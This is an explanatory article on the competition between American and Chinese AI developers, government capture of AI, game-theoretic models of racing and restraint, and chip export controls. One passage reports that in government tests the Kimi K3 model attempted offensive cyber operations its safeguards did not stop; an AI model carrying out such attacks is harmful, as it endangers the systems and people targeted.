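# International cooperation among AI developers to avoid an arms race and military takeover of advanced AI

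## What the race is, who is in it, and what government capture means

International cooperation on advanced AI means agreements among the companies and governments that build it, made so that none of them has to cut safety work for fear of falling behind. People who propose such agreements often also fear that a government, alarmed by the same competition, will take the technology from its developers and use it for war. Whether cooperation would prevent that outcome or cause it is disputed.

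An AI race is competition in which each side speeds up, or cuts safety work, because it fears that another will reach advanced AI first. That goal is vague, because advanced AI covers everything from the level of the best current models to systems that exceed humans at nearly all mental work. A system that far exceeds humans is a superintelligence. Many writers instead use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, published by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, lets each contributor define AGI. Most defined it as a system that does a wide range of valuable tasks at least as well as a person, with some autonomy. A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable models of the day.

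Those models need compute, the computing power to train and run them, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Analysts measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would do the same work. Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), puts the world total at 17.1 million, after growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of that total, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips in AI data centres. Because compute depends on physical goods from so few firms, governments can count and restrict it, so many proposals for controlling the race involve compute.

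Recursive self-improvement is AI doing a growing share of the work of building its successors. *Beyond MAD?* (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018) describes the extreme version, in which a general AI improves itself until it exceeds human intelligence by an unpredictable amount. In a milder version, AI writes and tests much of the next model's code while people stay in charge. In either case, a lead of a few months could help a developer extend that lead, and a developer who believes this has more reason to fear coming second.

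### Who is racing

The leading American developers in December 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Meta and Amazon some way behind. Their main Chinese rivals are Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen), ByteDance and Xiaomi. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of data from the independent research group Epoch AI, puts the United States and China far ahead of all other countries.

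American labs have invested in models that need enormous compute, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on China. Chinese developers have steady state support but are short of advanced chips because of US export controls, and they have focused on open development and rapid deployment. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters and run the model.

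The Chinese and US governments are both involved in the race. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how China has had a national AI plan since 2017 and how its military and security agencies have long sought AI for attack and defence. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, to evaluate Chinese models and assess the state of international competition.

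The newest estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones comes from the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap depends on the date used. Kimi's was 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot published the weights, and about seven weeks on October 23, when customers could already use the model, as Willison (2026) noted at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

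Other estimates of China's lag are longer. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading US models in May. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) then found that a Chinese model released in June roughly matched an OpenAI model from the previous December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months overall in May, and of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October. According to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), export controls and American firms' efforts to stop rivals from copying their models could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

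Much of the spread comes from the choice of test. Public tests make models look about equal when scores are near the maximum. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 95.5%. On a software test that CAISI keeps private so developers can't train on it, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%.

For a similar reason, the widely quoted gap of "3 percent" is not very informative. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, quotes the figure, as does a report by The Next Web (2026) on the Stanford survey, where it refers to the difference between 1,503 and 1,464 points on a leaderboard of users' preferences. A percentage difference between such ratings has no fixed meaning. On the usual scale for these ratings, a lead of 39 points means that users would prefer the American model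 about 56 times in 100. The evidence fairly supports a gap of three to eight months between public models, but nobody outside the labs knows the gap between private ones.

### Three contests under one name

"The AI race" can mean companies competing for customers, states competing to lead in AI, or militaries competing to field AI weapons. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy distinguished the military race for autonomous weapons from the race for the first general AI, and within the latter they treated firms and states separately. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, in an article cited by the RAND collection's editors, count five races between the United States and China alone. The distinctions matter because a remedy for one race may not affect the others. For example, a ban on autonomous weapons would not slow the release of chatbots.

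The contests do intensify one another, though, and Kimi K3 is an example. The start-up Moonshot released it as a commercial product in July 2026. It shook financial markets and within days had become a government concern. Chow (2026) judged in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the success of Chinese models had put American AI policy at a crossroads. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported new threats from the Trump administration amid accusations of intellectual property theft.

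Those accusations had started as a business grievance. American labs had complained since early 2026 of "adversarial distillation", the training of a model on a rival's outputs. By April the White House had issued a memorandum against it, according to a critical Chinese account, Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). It also describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google setting up a joint mechanism to counter the practice, which suggests that competitors can cooperate when they share an opponent.

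Kimi K3 also bears on the military contest. When CAISI and its British counterpart tested it, it outperformed GLM-5.2 at cyberattack tasks, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can also remove its safeguards. Intelligence agencies were already worried. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) quotes an April warning from the Five Eyes alliance that AI able to cripple governments was months away. A commercial product therefore gave rival governments a military reason to hurry, though none of this is evidence that an army has used Kimi K3.

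### What counts as government capture

Government capture occurs when a state gains effective control over a developer's technology, against the developer's wishes or beyond what the developer agreed to. A state has effective control if it can decide what the systems do or override the developer's limits on them. The main concern here is military use.

If a developer signs a contract to supply an army, knowing what the army wants, the government has not captured it, however objectionable the use, because the developer set terms and can let the contract lapse. Some critics will think a willing supplier is worse than an unwilling one, but their objection is to the developer's conduct, and protecting developers from the state would not address it.

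Capture is hard to identify when a state changes the terms of a contract after signing it. The test is whether the developer can still leave and take its technology with it. If officials ask for wider uses and the developer can refuse by giving up the contract, the two are bargaining. It becomes capture if the state goes ahead with the new uses anyway, or makes refusal so damaging that the developer cannot in practice leave.

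A law that compels developers is government capture when it gives the state control over how a model is used, for instance by ordering a developer to supply the model to the armed forces or remove its restrictions. Laws that require testing before release or ban the sale of chips abroad do not give the state that control, so they are ordinary regulation. Nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership or direct command of the developer, is the most complete form of capture because the developer has no terms of use left to enforce.

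All this assumes that the developer has aims separate from the government's, which a state project does not. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a Chinese company does. Axios reports that American and European regulators worry about Alibaba's alleged ties to state entities, which the company denies.

### An early statement of both concerns

Brian Tomasik's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), a short essay for the Foundational Research Institute that he revised until 2016, was an early discussion of both an AI race and a state takeover. Tomasik argues that unless the militaries of powerful countries are very naive, they will not leave advanced AI in private hands indefinitely. He expects that the US military would at some point confiscate the work from Google or Facebook, if it was not already secretly ahead of them. He cites the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET,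 the forerunner of the internet, as proof that the US government can make technical breakthroughs when it tries. He allows that AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to react, or that the developers might stay hidden or find a country to shelter them. Otherwise he expects governments to control AI development "or at least partner closely with Google". Confiscation would be government capture, but a partnership would not necessarily be.

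So far, the milder half of that forecast has been more accurate. Private companies still build the leading American models, and do so publicly, even though none of Tomasik's exceptions has applied. Governments may be content to buy what they need as long as companies will sell it. However, Tomasik gave no date, and his argument depends on how dangerous the technology looks to governments, which is changing quickly.

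In the second half of the essay, Tomasik argues that hostility between states makes governments more inclined to use AI as a weapon and more willing to skimp on safety to improve their odds of winning. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have formally modelled the pressure to skimp on safety. Tomasik's reasoning assumes that whoever builds the first general AI can take over the world, a large claim that he makes without much argument. The political scientist James Fearon rejects this claim in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, arguing that even a state with huge AI-driven advantages could not safely invade a rival that has nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, the winner would gain less than Tomasik supposed, although leaders who expect to gain world domination may still race.

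Tomasik writes that a race between governments "could easily be preferable" to one among a dozen private developers. That many private parties might never coordinate, he argues, and governments that understood the problem could impose moratoria on private work.

Tomasik also worried about publishing the essay. A friend had pointed out that governments that heard about AI arms races might start one sooner, leaving less time to prepare. The concern had some support. When the philosopher David Chalmers raised AI risk with cadets and staff at West Point, their consensus was that the United States would not block the technology, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get it first. Tomasik's gut feeling was that discussion was still worth the risk. Films had already made the basic idea famous, and governments could hardly design ways to check that others were keeping an agreement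 about a technology they did not understand. He also thought that states that considered the matter decades ahead would see that they had time to negotiate and be less likely to panic. If he was wrong, people could promote international cooperation on other grounds without mentioning the arms race.

The argument from early warning is much weaker now that the decades it depended on have passed. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes the United States and China racing to build more powerful models while voicing their own concerns about them, so the idea can no longer be kept secret. A narrower form of the friend's worry still applies. In his contribution to the RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI can drive them to attack even when those beliefs are false, so exaggerated talk of a race could still do harm.

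People fall into several camps on what to do now. Some want the United States, or the most careful developer, to win and use the lead for safety. Sarah Kreps offers a variant of this view, arguing that a faster and more transparent race could be safer because the danger lies in a long period when nobody knows what the other side has. Advocates of deterrence expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance and want to base stability on that threat, an approach called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Others want developers to adopt pacing, a deliberate limit on how fast capabilities improve, so that safety work can keep up. Those who doubt that companies can bind one another want states to agree on a halt to development beyond a set level, or on a shared project. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy propose one such project, modeled on the International Space Station, in which countries would jointly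 build a single general AI under a United Nations agency. Within each camp, people also disagree about whether governments or developers should have the last word on military use.

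## Why a developer or country that is cautious alone loses ground

Unilateral caution means slowing down or adding safeguards without any promise that rivals will do the same. A cautious developer loses ground because safety work uses time, staff and compute that could have gone into capability. A rival that skips the work releases its model earlier, wins customers and can spend the revenue on more chips. Recursive self-improvement could then widen the gap.

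By Raschka's count, a three-month pause by the leading American developers could use up their whole lead over the best Chinese open-weight model. The loss might be somewhat smaller if, as the American labs complain, Chinese developers learn partly from the outputs of American models, because a pause would then slow them too.

One party's caution may also protect nobody. If the first system to reach some level of capability is the one that matters, safety depends on how careful its builder was, and a developer or country that has fallen behind will not be the one that builds it.

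### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this reasoning mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. So if a team wins with a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%, however careful the losers were.

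Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds AI safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds the rival's win. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by a margin D. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To win, the laggard has to make up the margin by setting its own safety below s − D, and its payoff from winning is then at most s − D, the chance that its AI works. If it accepts defeat instead, the leader's AI works with probability s and the laggard gets 1 − e in that case, for an expected payoff of s(1 − e). Undercutting the leader is therefore not worth it as long as

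s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1. This matches the formula in the paper. (Strictly, lower levels can be equilibria too, if the laggard has already cut its own safety further. D/e is where two teams that start from full safety and keep cutting a little at a time come to rest.)

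With a margin of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster | Laggard's payoff, whether or not it undercuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |

The leader is equally capable in all three rows. Only the enmity differs, and that changes the risk from 80% to zero. Although the laggard never wins, its presence determines how careful the leader can be without losing the race.

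Under the same rules, a leader that insists on full safety loses the race but makes disaster less likely. Suppose enmity is 0.4. The laggard can then win with a safety level just under 0.8, and it has no reason to go lower. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 20%, while the leader's payoff barely changes, from 0.5 to 0.48. With enmity at 1, the risk falls from 80% to 20%, but the leader's payoff falls from 0.2 to zero, so a team that hates its rival enough will refuse to give up first place. This is some evidence against the worry that lone caution protects nobody, but it depends on the overtaking team being just as competent at safety and having no third team close behind it.

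Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what the teams know. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 2, meaning that a team which abandons all precautions gains half the distance between the weakest possible team and the strongest:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% | 0% |
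| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% |

Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

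Surprisingly, the risk in the model is never higher when teams know nothing about their position than when they know more. A team that knows nothing sees little to gain from a small cut in safety, whereas a leader that can see a rival close behind knows it has to cut. This result counts against Sarah Kreps's proposal for a faster and more transparent race, but the model does support her view in one case. When enmity is low and skimping on safety gives a big advantage, teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only their own strength (67% risk against 78% when both μ and e are 0.5). Real developers are somewhere between these cases, since public tests reveal the strength of released models but outsiders don't know what the labs haven't released.

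The model is useful for showing the direction of each factor's effect. Its percentages are not forecasts, because it assumes that one winner takes everything and that added safety slows development at a fixed rate.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Much of the argument about cooperation depends on whether a developer or government would hold back if it knew its rival was going to. In a prisoner's dilemma it would not, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both held back. Nuclear arms are the usual example. Suppose that building them uses 1 unit of a country's resources and lets it take 2 units from an unarmed rival. Each country then builds, and both end up 1 unit worse off than if neither had.

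In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other does, but goes for the rabbit if they expect the other not to help. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argued in Fortune (2026) that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race. In their version, the stag stands partly for preventing mistakes, such as a spiral of escalation after one side overestimates the other. This is a more modest goal than limiting development, and two countries could share it while still competing to build the best models.

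A single model can produce both games. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less into reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by c.

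Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be one quarter. If the danger is small, with c = 1, the payoffs (Country 1's first) are:

| Low danger | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives Country 1 a payoff of 7 instead of 6 if its rival holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if its rival races. Now let c = 3:

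| High danger | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Country 1 races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Racing against a restrained rival now yields 5, less than the 6 from joint restraint, so the game has become a stag hunt. The switch happens where c equals the competitive gain from racing, (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 here. Suppose a catastrophe would lower each country's payoff by 20. A government is then in a prisoner's dilemma if it thinks racing adds less than a 10% chance of catastrophe, and in a stag hunt if it thinks racing adds more.

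Mutual racing is still an equilibrium in the second table, so a stag hunt does not guarantee restraint. For a country to hold back, its confidence that its rival will do the same must be at least the competitive gain divided by the size of the danger, c. That is 2/3, or 67%, when c = 3, and 33% when c = 6. When the danger is smaller than the gain, the required confidence exceeds 100%, so no amount of trust is enough. Players who distrust each other race in both games, so nobody can tell which game is being played from the fact that everyone is racing.

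*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, argues for the stag hunt using a simpler model in which a pause means that nobody builds superintelligence. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the probability of doom passes W/(W + L), where W is how good winning would be and L is how bad doom would be. This threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability at 10% or more.

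That formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race, which matters a great deal in the model by Abraham and colleagues. This is because restraint means halting in the formula but only slowing down in the model. If both sides halt, neither can lose to the other, so a side that trusts the halt has no reason to break it out of fear of losing. If both only slow down, someone still wins, and each side is still tempted to speed up to avoid coming second. By this logic, a trusted halt is more stable than a trusted agreement to slow down, though it also requires both sides to give up more.

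The argument's weak point is its assumption about how bad doom is relative to how good victory is. A commenter on the post objected that getting superintelligence soon could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The poster doubted that government decision-makers think this way but allowed that the heads of AI labs might. A leader who does may prefer restraint only if the probability of doom is much higher.

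### Is mutual restraint rational for the United States and China?

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for each state. The companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, adds that states can limit development and deployment in ways outsiders can verify and audit.

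Restraint has to be the better choice for each state, given that the other restrains itself. It is not enough that both states prefer joint restraint to joint racing, because they do so even in a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, a stag hunt meets this condition and a prisoner's dilemma does not, but two governments are in a stag hunt only if several things are true of them.

Both sides must believe that racing is dangerous, even when they do it themselves. President Xi has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, but ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes each country as seeing the other as the problem. That may mean each government fears only its rival's AI. A country that expects no danger from its own acceleration gets a payoff of 8 from racing against a restrained rival and 6 from holding back too. It also gains 2 by racing if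 the rival races, so it will race however dangerous it thinks the other side is.

The prize for coming first must also be limited. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* supports Martin and Kelly on this point, arguing that AI development has no clear finish line and that rivals will copy whatever a leader builds, as the Soviet Union did when it ended America's nuclear monopoly after four years. It puts the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at two to three months, at the low end of current estimates. A smaller prize reduces A − B, which brings the situation closer to a stag hunt. A separate reply to those who still think the prize is overwhelming is that the same assumptions make racing unwise.

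The country that is behind must also gain something from restraint. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to use the threat of throttling to bargain for a mutual deal. The tables treat the two countries as equals, but if a deal froze the present order, China's payoff from joint restraint would be lower than America's.

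Lastly, each must expect the other to comply. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, and that enforceable limits could provide this confidence without trust. By contrast, Dodge and Hochberg, in an essay for the American defence think tank NIPP (2026), argue that Beijing wants arms control on AI because it intends to cheat while American law holds American firms to the terms. They compare this with German conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct in the Cold War. These precedents show that states sometimes cheat, but not what China believes about the danger of AI. Dodge and Hochberg in effect assume that China is playing a prisoner's dilemma, whereas a government with the payoffs in the high-danger table would lose by cheating on a partner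 that complied.

Martin and Kelly's conclusion therefore holds for two governments that both fear their own AI and can check on each other. There is little evidence that either government is that afraid. Verification could make each more confident about the other's conduct, but it can't make either fear its own AI.

### What later models add

Countries choose repeatedly, so they can watch each other and respond. Game theorists have long known that this can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. The threat of retaliation can keep both sides cooperating if they care enough about the future and do not know which round will be the last. If they do know, neither has a reason to cooperate in the final round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first.

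AGI complicates this because its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore give AGI some chance of arriving in each round, with smaller returns from ordinary AI progress until then. If countries fix their strategies at the outset, a prisoner's dilemma remains one unless caution earns more than racing before AGI arrives, which seems unlikely in a market that rewards the newest model. Restraint is easier to sustain if each country can respond to a violation by racing permanently. With the payoffs in the low-danger table, and interim returns that don't depend on anyone's choices, the paper's condition implies that restraint holds if the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below 50%.

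A round here is the time it takes one side to notice that the other has sped up and to respond. Slow detection and fast progress both make cheating more attractive. With recursive self-improvement, a six-month delay that would otherwise be a nuisance could give the cheater a decisive head start.

In evolutionary models, strategies that do well spread because others copy them, so the models need not assume that players calculate at all. Han and colleagues have used this approach to study how rewards, punishments and sanctions between developers can promote cooperation. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, object that one such model assumes a kind of natural selection that can weed out unsafe developers. If a single failure harms everyone, there may be nobody left to learn from it.

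In Stafford and Trager's own model, two countries accumulate knowledge at an uncertain rate. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research. Stafford and Trager take the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. Sharing knowledge can work when paying the rival to stay out would not. The leader would stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch, and the rival would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats.

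In this model, when the rewards for winning are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. An article in Lawfare argues more simply that the closer a contest for powerful military technology is, the more sense a truce makes. The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support, since a leader with a tiny margin sets its safety close to zero and so has the most to gain from an agreement. But Stafford and Trager's result suggests that near-equals may also find an agreement harder to keep.

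AI is in one way easier to share than nuclear technology. According to a commentary from LawAI, a model is computer code, which its owner can copy for a rival and still use. However, the nuclear bargain relies on a rough separation between power stations and bombs. A general-purpose model that helps with medicine may also help with cyberattacks, so it is not obvious what the leader could safely share.

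Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, adds gains from shared safety work. In each period, developers decide whether to contribute to a common pool of knowledge, which becomes more valuable as more of them join. The pool gives developers a reason to cooperate besides fear of disaster. Cooperation is stable if the gains from the pool exceed the gains from going alone, audits are affordable and punishments are credible. However, the proof is only a sketch, and it uses a theorem that assumes players observe one another perfectly, whereas the model's audits miss a fifth of violations.

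The model also contains an argument against this kind of cooperation. Young observes that secrecy is inefficient because a lab working alone misses what others have found. Rivals who stop sharing slow one another down by repeating experiments and running into dead ends that others have already explored. A hostile race pushes each side to cut safety work, but each side also misses some of the ideas that would make capability grow faster. A friendly race could therefore bring dangerous systems sooner. Young sees faster and safer progress as a benefit of cooperation, but people who mainly want more time before advanced AI arrives will see the speed as a drawback.

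Developers would struggle to share safety research while keeping the rest of their research private, because the two overlap. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product. Ideas also spread between hostile developers when they publish open-weight models and train on each other's outputs, so secrecy probably slows development less than it would if nothing left the laboratories.

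### What the models leave out

Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices. But American companies also have investors and customers, and falling behind can cost them funding long before anyone builds AGI. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin writes that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely even though the heads of rival companies are asking for one. A company may want a general slowdown and still see no way to begin one. There are also more than two players, so any two that agree to hold back must worry about a third that has not.

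Another assumption in the models is that racing helps the racer, but Abraham and colleagues mention two ways it might not. A hasty developer could cause minor accidents that turn the public against it and stall its work, and a follower could do better than the leader by building on the leader's discoveries. In either case, being cautious alone would be less of a disadvantage than it seems.

When developers are uncertain who is ahead, a leader that underestimates its lead may cut safety unnecessarily. In the earlier two-team example, suppose the true margin is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4. If the leader wrongly believes its margin is only 0.1, it sets its safety at 0.25 instead of 0.5, which raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 75%, even though it would have won anyway. Current estimates of China's lag range from about two to nine months, so a leader could easily make this mistake.

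The basic models' most damaging omission may be disagreement about the risk, since they give every player the same view of it. Suppose Country 1 has the payoffs in the low-danger table and Country 2 has those in the high-danger table. Country 1 races whatever Country 2 does. Country 2 would hold back if Country 1 did, but it knows that Country 1 won't, so it races too, for a payoff of 3 instead of 1.

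## The case for winning the race, and the reply that rivals would not allow it

A government that expects its rival to race no matter what has no reason to hold back. Many American advocates of racing believe China is such a rival and conclude that the United States should make sure it wins.

### The argument for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay that reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington. He expected superintelligence to bring a military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his prediction that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Aschenbrenner argued that because China was still in contention, "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

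Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who by 2026 was calling for a slowdown, made a similar argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority" and to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. He hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the Soviet collapse, which left the democracies without a serious rival. He thought such a position could last because AI systems can help make smarter ones, so "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025).

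Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reduce the case for racing to four assumptions before arguing against it. The assumptions are that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first gains a decisive advantage (enough to overpower everyone else), that a country's security depends on who that is, and that at least one rival is already racing or soon will be. If all four are true, a country that holds back will still have to live with AGI, possibly controlled by a dictatorship that can make its rule permanent and worldwide.

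Racers can accept that AGI is dangerous, and many see a big lead as the best protection, because a developer nine months ahead could spend six of those months on safety and still finish first. Alignment research, the work of making AI act as its designers intend, may also require powerful systems, both to study and to do some of the research. In that case a general slowdown would slow safety work too. Racers add that AGI could cure diseases and raise living standards, and that people would go without those benefits during any delay.

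The Trump administration made winning the AI race official policy in July 2025, when its AI Action Plan called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Winning need not mean being first to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common American aim of staying generally ahead of China in technology, which a government can pursue without believing that any single system would decide the contest. Most objections to racing apply only to people who expect a decisive advantage.

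### Export controls

A country can protect its lead by slowing its rivals as well as by speeding up itself. Advanced chips are the obvious target, since American companies design most of them. Controls on chips also make stolen models less useful. As Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, points out, a shortage of compute could keep China from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

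The controls have had a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not legally buy a top Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department moved to close it by restricting exports to data centres that supply "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies from countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia (*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). It takes effect after 90 days (Inquisitr, *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips*, 2026), in mid-February 2027.

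The administration is divided over how far to go. Earlier in November, in the White House Situation Room, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department regulates the sales. The rule then came out in the same week as Trump's planned visit to China, and Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that officials were preparing for a Chinese response. So in late 2026 the United States is trying to hold China back while negotiating with it.

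Smuggling has weakened the controls. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, that is equivalent to about a million H100s, or roughly 6% of the world total in the Stanford survey. Nanos and his co-authors expect more legislation from Congress, but new rules will not remove chips that Chinese companies already have.

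Controls can also encourage the target country to find ways around its shortage. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, a strong model built with far less computing infrastructure than American developers used. Supporters of racing can fairly reply that DeepSeek would have done even better with more chips. The controls probably slow China down, but they are unlikely to create the long, secure lead that the argument for racing depends on.

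### How China sees the contest

Beijing has objected to broad chip controls since they began in 2022, calling them an attempt to hold back China's development. It aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. Jason Ross Arnold writes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that Chinese labs describe their work in terms of that national goal, whereas the big American labs say they are aiming for AGI or superintelligence.

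China may therefore be in a different race from the one that Aschenbrenner described. In a 2025 study that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investments supported the claim that it was racing to AGI. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

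Some of this evidence is more than a year old, and a secret project would not show up in public rhetoric. It still counts against the assumption that China is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that Americans could make the assumption true by acting on it, because a Chinese government that sees the United States racing for dominance has more reason to do the same. They argued in July 2025 that no AGI race was under way, citing modest government investment and the many frontier models that developers were giving away. Chinese developers still give away many of their models, but the US government has become much more involved since then.

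Chinese strategists also have a military reason to dislike American talk of winning. Katzke and Futerman report that these strategists see stability as depending on mutual vulnerability, where each power can still badly hurt the other. An American "eternal 1991" would end that mutual vulnerability, so a Chinese official who takes the phrase seriously would see it as a plan to leave China defenceless.

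### Would the winner get what it raced for?

Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' assumptions and argue that those assumptions make racing a bad idea. They say superintelligence would give one state a decisive advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in military power. If progress were gradual, rivals could build their own systems or interfere before the leader gained that advantage. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, the obstacle James Fearon raised.

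Such a leap may not happen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest thinking of AI progress as a series of capability levels. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. Theft also makes a wide gap harder to keep. They rate AI companies' security at about two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can withstand the best-resourced state hackers.

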